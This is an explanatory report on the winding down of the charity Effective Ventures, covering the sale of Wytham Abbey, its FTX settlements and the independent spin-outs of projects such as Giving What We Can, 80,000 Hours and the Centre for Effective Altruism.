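EV UK put the house on the market in 2024 for £15 million, roughly what it had paid. According to *Wytham, Oxford, Oxfordshire, OX2 27 bed detached house for sale*, the asking price fell to £12 million on 25 April 2025 and to £5.95 million on 22 August. The estate agents Savills and property experts at Knight Frank had advised the last cut because the market for country houses was weak. EV completed the sale on 11 November 2025 for £6 million. It had chosen not to wait for the market to recover because it thought that would be speculating on property prices.

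Habryka was therefore right about the loss, because EV recovered only 40% of what it had paid. A reader commenting on *Guy Raveh's Quick takes* remarked that buyers of unusual, expensive properties often lose heavily when they have to sell under pressure. Open Philanthropy's assumption about resale value was badly wrong. The low price also weakens the case for selling, because £6 million can pay for much less charitable work than £15 million. But it does not affect Daniel's finding that the events were not worth their running costs.

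EV UK recorded an impairment loss of £8,593,798 on Wytham Abbey in its FY25 accounts. Accountants record such a loss when an asset is worth less than its book value, which is normally its cost minus depreciation. A reader can work out the figure from the notes to the accounts. Wytham had cost just over £15 million, including small later additions, and EV UK had charged about £450,000 of depreciation, leaving a book value of about £14.6 million. The trustees reduced this to £6 million, the price the buyer later paid.

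The charity had spent the money in 2022, so no cash left it when it recorded the loss. The difference between the purchase and sale prices was larger, at almost £9 million, because the impairment did not include earlier depreciation. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported that EV UK's spending rose to £37.5 million in FY25, even though most of its projects were leaving. The rise was due to the impairment, without which spending fell from £35.3 million to £28.9 million.

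Press reports and other accounts give different figures for Wytham partly because they refer to different things.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| £17.3 million | Open Philanthropy's two grants for purchase, renovation and running costs |
| £17 million | The grant income that EV UK recorded in FY22 |
| £14,976,340 | The cost of the purchase in EV UK's accounts, often rounded to £15 million |
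| £6 million | The sale price according to EV and its accounts |
| £5.95 million | The final asking price, which Civil Society gave as the sale price |

Open Philanthropy puts the two grants at £17,300,000. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* lists £17,324,697, probably from another version of the same grant page. EV UK's figure for FY22 is lower, possibly because some of the money arrived later.

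EV first promised the proceeds, after selling costs, to high-impact charities. In May 2024 it added that it would use some of the money for its own general costs, as the terms of the original grant allowed.

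## Why and how the projects left

FTX's bankruptcy put every EV project at legal risk, including those that had taken no money from FTX. FTX and its foundation had given EV money in 2022, and the bankruptcy estate, which recovers assets for creditors, might demand it back. The projects were not separate legal entities, so the estate would have to pursue EV UK or EV US. A claim over money given to one project therefore threatened a charity that held the funds and paid the staff of many others.

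The danger also limited what people could say. In November and December 2022, EV's staff and board members needed central approval for any public comment on FTX, because lawyers had warned that such comments carried significant legal risk. CEA had good reason to speak openly to a worried community, but a careless remark by one of its employees could have harmed projects that had no interest in the discussion. William MacAskill, then a trustee of EV UK, tried several times to publish a statement, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. From February 2023, staff needed approval only for comments on EV's relationship with FTX or its own legal structure.

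Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later concluded that the policy had been too cautious and that the movement's leaders had lost some trust because of it. He remained unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake.

### The settlements and the two investigations

Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that both charities had settled with the FTX estate. Together they paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK paid £3,340,021 (roughly $4 million), and EV US paid the rest. The money came either from FTX originally or from donors who supported this use of their gifts, so the projects could now assure new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), its settlement also released it from all possible claims by the estate.

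EV had meanwhile commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees and project leaders, had known about the criminal fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. EV published only the conclusion, to protect confidences and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check how Mintz reached it. The finding also leaves open whether anyone at EV should have been more suspicious of FTX.

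The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into EV UK in December 2022. It reported in May 2024 that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly after FTX collapsed and had complied with their legal duties. By then, however, the projects EV UK hosted had belonged to a charity under investigation for 17 months. EV UK treated the publicity as a risk to its reputation and hired public relations consultants.

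### The decision to break up

EV UK's trustees decided in November 2023 to turn all the projects into independent organisations, and the board of EV US did the same. The boards had just spent a year reforming the two charities, which now both had chief executives and in-house lawyers. EV had also introduced rules to stop a project from running out of money without warning. Nick Beckstead and MacAskill, who had stayed out of all FTX discussions because of their roles at the FTX Foundation, had left EV UK's board in August and September.

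EV announced the break-up together with the settlements and presented it as possible now that the FTX matter was closed. An earlier split would probably have been difficult, since neither charity knew how much it would have to repay.

Robinson gave several reasons for the decision. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and separation would stop a lawsuit or scandal at one project from spreading to the rest. He argued that a charity with a lot of money attracts lawsuits, and that every additional activity gives someone else a possible reason to sue. He thought Longview and GovAI had very little to gain from belonging to the same legal entity.

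The projects also needed different things from their host. Some made grants, but most did not. Some wanted to speak publicly as part of the EA movement, while others avoided the label. Any rule for the whole group was therefore a compromise, and it annoyed different projects for different reasons. After FTX, for example, EV checked the background of everyone likely to give more than $50,000 and kept a central list of people whose money it would refuse. At least one project decided not to approach a donor because of these checks. A project that left EV could decide for itself how cautious to be.

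Robinson also argued that a separate board for each project would supervise it more closely. Even after the charities had hired chief executives, their boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, and they spent most of that time on EV as a whole.

Separate boards would also address critics' complaint in 2022 that one small board controlled many organisations that looked separate. The break-up has ended that legal control, but many of the new board members come from the same circle. 80,000 Hours (2025) named seven people to its two boards. One worked at Open Philanthropy and previously at 80,000 Hours, one was EV's general counsel, one was Longview's chief operating officer, and one was CEA's chief operating officer and a former EV board member. The last three are the entire board of the new 80,000 Hours charity.

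One reason for this is that Robinson found it hard to recruit board members who understood the movement and were willing to take on demanding, exposed roles. Seven board members at one project also have less power than five who oversee a dozen projects. But this would only partly satisfy a critic who worried about a small group running the movement, particularly because Open Philanthropy remained the main funder of several projects.

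Robinson's strongest argument is for separating the projects' risks, because FTX's collapse had shown that shared liability could harm them. That argument alone did not require EV to close. EV could have kept the small projects, or given each one an advisory board, which Robinson thought worth trying if EV had continued. He concluded that a new host would be better than a reformed EV, which had a damaged reputation and needed two boards and two chief executives.

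### What independence cost

An independent project must arrange its own accounts, payroll, legal advice and hiring. This work burdens small projects most, because an organisation with five employees needs a payroll system and a functioning board just as one with sixty does. Robinson acknowledged the burden but did not expect it to reduce the projects' impact significantly. He also reported that some project leaders still thought joining EV had been a good choice, and that other organisations were asking to join even during the crisis.

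EA Funds avoided the problem by merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In explaining the merger, CEA said it was "devilishly difficult" to run a non-profit that raises money and makes grants in several countries.

Leaving was expensive for large projects too. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant to EV UK to help pay for CEA's exit. Open Philanthropy also made a grant to EV US for the same purpose.

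### How a spin-out works

Giving What We Can (GWWC) was the first of the four community organisations to leave. It announced its plan in December 2023 and completed the move about nine months later.

GWWC could not own anything, so it first needed legal entities that could. By June 2024 it had set them up in three countries. GWWC's *Privacy Policy* lists Giving What We Can USA Inc., a public charity, and Giving What We Can UK, a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. It also lists the Canadian non-profit that GWWC later decided not to develop. GWWC said the Canadian board was considering whether to close the entity or leave it dormant until someone else wanted it.

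Forming a company is usually quick, but obtaining charitable status takes longer because the authorities must first decide that the organisation's purposes are charitable. Donors generally cannot claim tax relief until they do. The new entity also needs a board, bank accounts and policies. EV let departing projects adapt its own policies.

The staff then move to the new employer. This can be complicated for foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer, and the Centre for Effective Altruism listed visas among the reasons its exit would take time. EV must also hand over contracts and intellectual property, such as the project's name and website. Leases can be among the largest commitments. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) transferred one lease in FY25 and another soon afterwards, which helped reduce its future lease payments from £3.5 million to about £55,000.

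Finally, EV has to transfer the project's money. GWWC's money was in restricted funds, which EV UK could grant to the new organisation for the same purposes. In FY25 it granted £4,908,020 to Giving What We Can UK. Most of this was probably money that donors had given through GWWC's website for other charities. EV UK's fund for such donations fell from £6.3 million to about £65,000 that year, while the fund for GWWC's own running costs started the year with only £87,000.

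Giving What We Can reported soon after leaving that it already felt the benefits of running its own operations.

80,000 Hours took about 16 months to leave and chose a different structure, dividing its work between two British entities. A non-profit company, 80,000 Hours Limited, runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service. A registered charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours told users the change would not affect its services, but it expected more control over its internal systems and staff benefits.

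Payments may continue after a project's official exit date. Three months after 80,000 Hours left, EV UK still held almost £1 million for it.

### When each project left

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s FY24 accounts give exact dates for the first four exits, and its FY25 accounts date the next three. Neither set gives a date for Asterisk, a magazine that belonged to EV US. EV UK had closed its own small account for the magazine by June 2024. Asterisk must have left EV US by early 2026, because CEA was then the only project left in either charity.

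| Project | Left EV | What it became | Held by EV UK on 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 | Independent organisation | Nothing |
| BlueDot Impact | 29 February 2024 | Independent organisation | Nothing |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 | Giving What We Can USA Inc. and Giving What We Can UK | £76,670 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 | Independent organisation | Nothing |
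| Forethought | 28 February 2025 | Independent organisation | £153,495 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours Limited and 80,000 Hours Foundation | £994,653 |
| Non-trivial | 11 April 2025 | Independent organisation | £118,093 |
| Asterisk | By early 2026 | No longer an EV project | Nothing |
| CEA, including EA Funds | Probably 2026 | Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc. and Centre for Effective Altruism UK | About £10 million |
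| Wytham Abbey | Closed in 2024 | House sold in November 2025 | House valued at £6 million |

The boards expected the process to take one to two years, and the seven projects with known dates all left within 17 months of the decision. Longview left about two months after the public announcement, so it had probably started preparing before then.

### Has CEA left?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was EV's largest project and had the most trouble leaving. In January 2024 it expected leaving to take 12 to 24 months. It later planned to leave together with EA Funds on 1 July 2025, but missed that date. In early 2026 it was aiming to leave in around the first half of the year.

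By then no other project was left to share risks with, and one reader asked why CEA was still leaving. CEA replied that it wanted a structure designed for a single organisation. EV needed one chief executive in Britain and another in America, whereas the new CEA would need only one. Robinson had stayed on as chief executive of EV US after taking over CEA in February 2024, because EV could not find a suitable replacement. He planned to withdraw from EV's decisions where the two roles conflicted.

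CEA has probably left since then. CEA's *Cookie Notice* identifies it as an American public charity, Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., and a British company, Centre for Effective Altruism UK. These entities don't prove that CEA has left, since GWWC had its new entities before it left. But CEA's *Meet the team*, which includes a chief operating officer who joined in June 2026, lists a separate board of three people, none of them a trustee of EV UK. Several former EV employees, including its head of finance, now work for CEA, and one employee's biography describes the spin-out as past work.

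Other notices conflict with this. Effective Ventures' *Privacy Policy* describes CEA as a project that the two charities sponsor jointly, and a footer on CEA's website has described it similarly. These are weaker evidence, because organisations often forget to update such texts. For example, EV UK's entry in the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* describes GWWC and 80,000 Hours as current projects, even though the financial figures beside it are for the year in which both left.

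### What remains of EV

EV UK has shrunk quickly.

| Financial year | Income | Spending | Funds at year end | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY23 | £62.0 million | £58.3 million | £46.9 million | 102 |
| FY24 | £31.7 million | £35.3 million | £43.3 million | 109 |
| FY25 | £12.1 million | £37.5 million | £17.8 million | 68 |

The £138.4 million of income in FY22 includes EV US, so it is not comparable with these figures. Spending in FY23 includes the FTX settlement, and spending in FY25 includes the £8.6 million loss on Wytham Abbey.

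Departures account for little of the £30 million fall in EV UK's income in FY24. Only Longview and BlueDot left that year, and together they had brought in about £3.4 million the year before. Most of the fall therefore came from a drop in grants and donations to the projects and activities that remained. Departures had a much larger effect on income in FY25, because five projects left. Open Philanthropy still provided £7.1 million that year, more than half of EV UK's income.

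The central team shrank more slowly than the projects it served. EV UK's average number of support staff fell by a quarter in FY25, from 16 to 12, while the number working on charitable activities fell by 40%, from 93 to 56. The remaining projects still needed accounts, legal advice and an audit, and EV also had to manage the exits.

Neither charity plans to host new projects. EV UK's trustees no longer prepare its accounts on the usual assumption that the organisation will continue. They first expected it to wind down in 2025 or later, then in 2026 or later. The two charities will probably dissolve, though Robinson left open what would happen to them as legal entities.

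CEA and EA Funds accounted for about £10 million of the £11.7 million in restricted funds that EV UK held in June 2025. Without them, EV UK has little to manage except the proceeds of Wytham Abbey and some small balances. One of these was £268,159 for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed.
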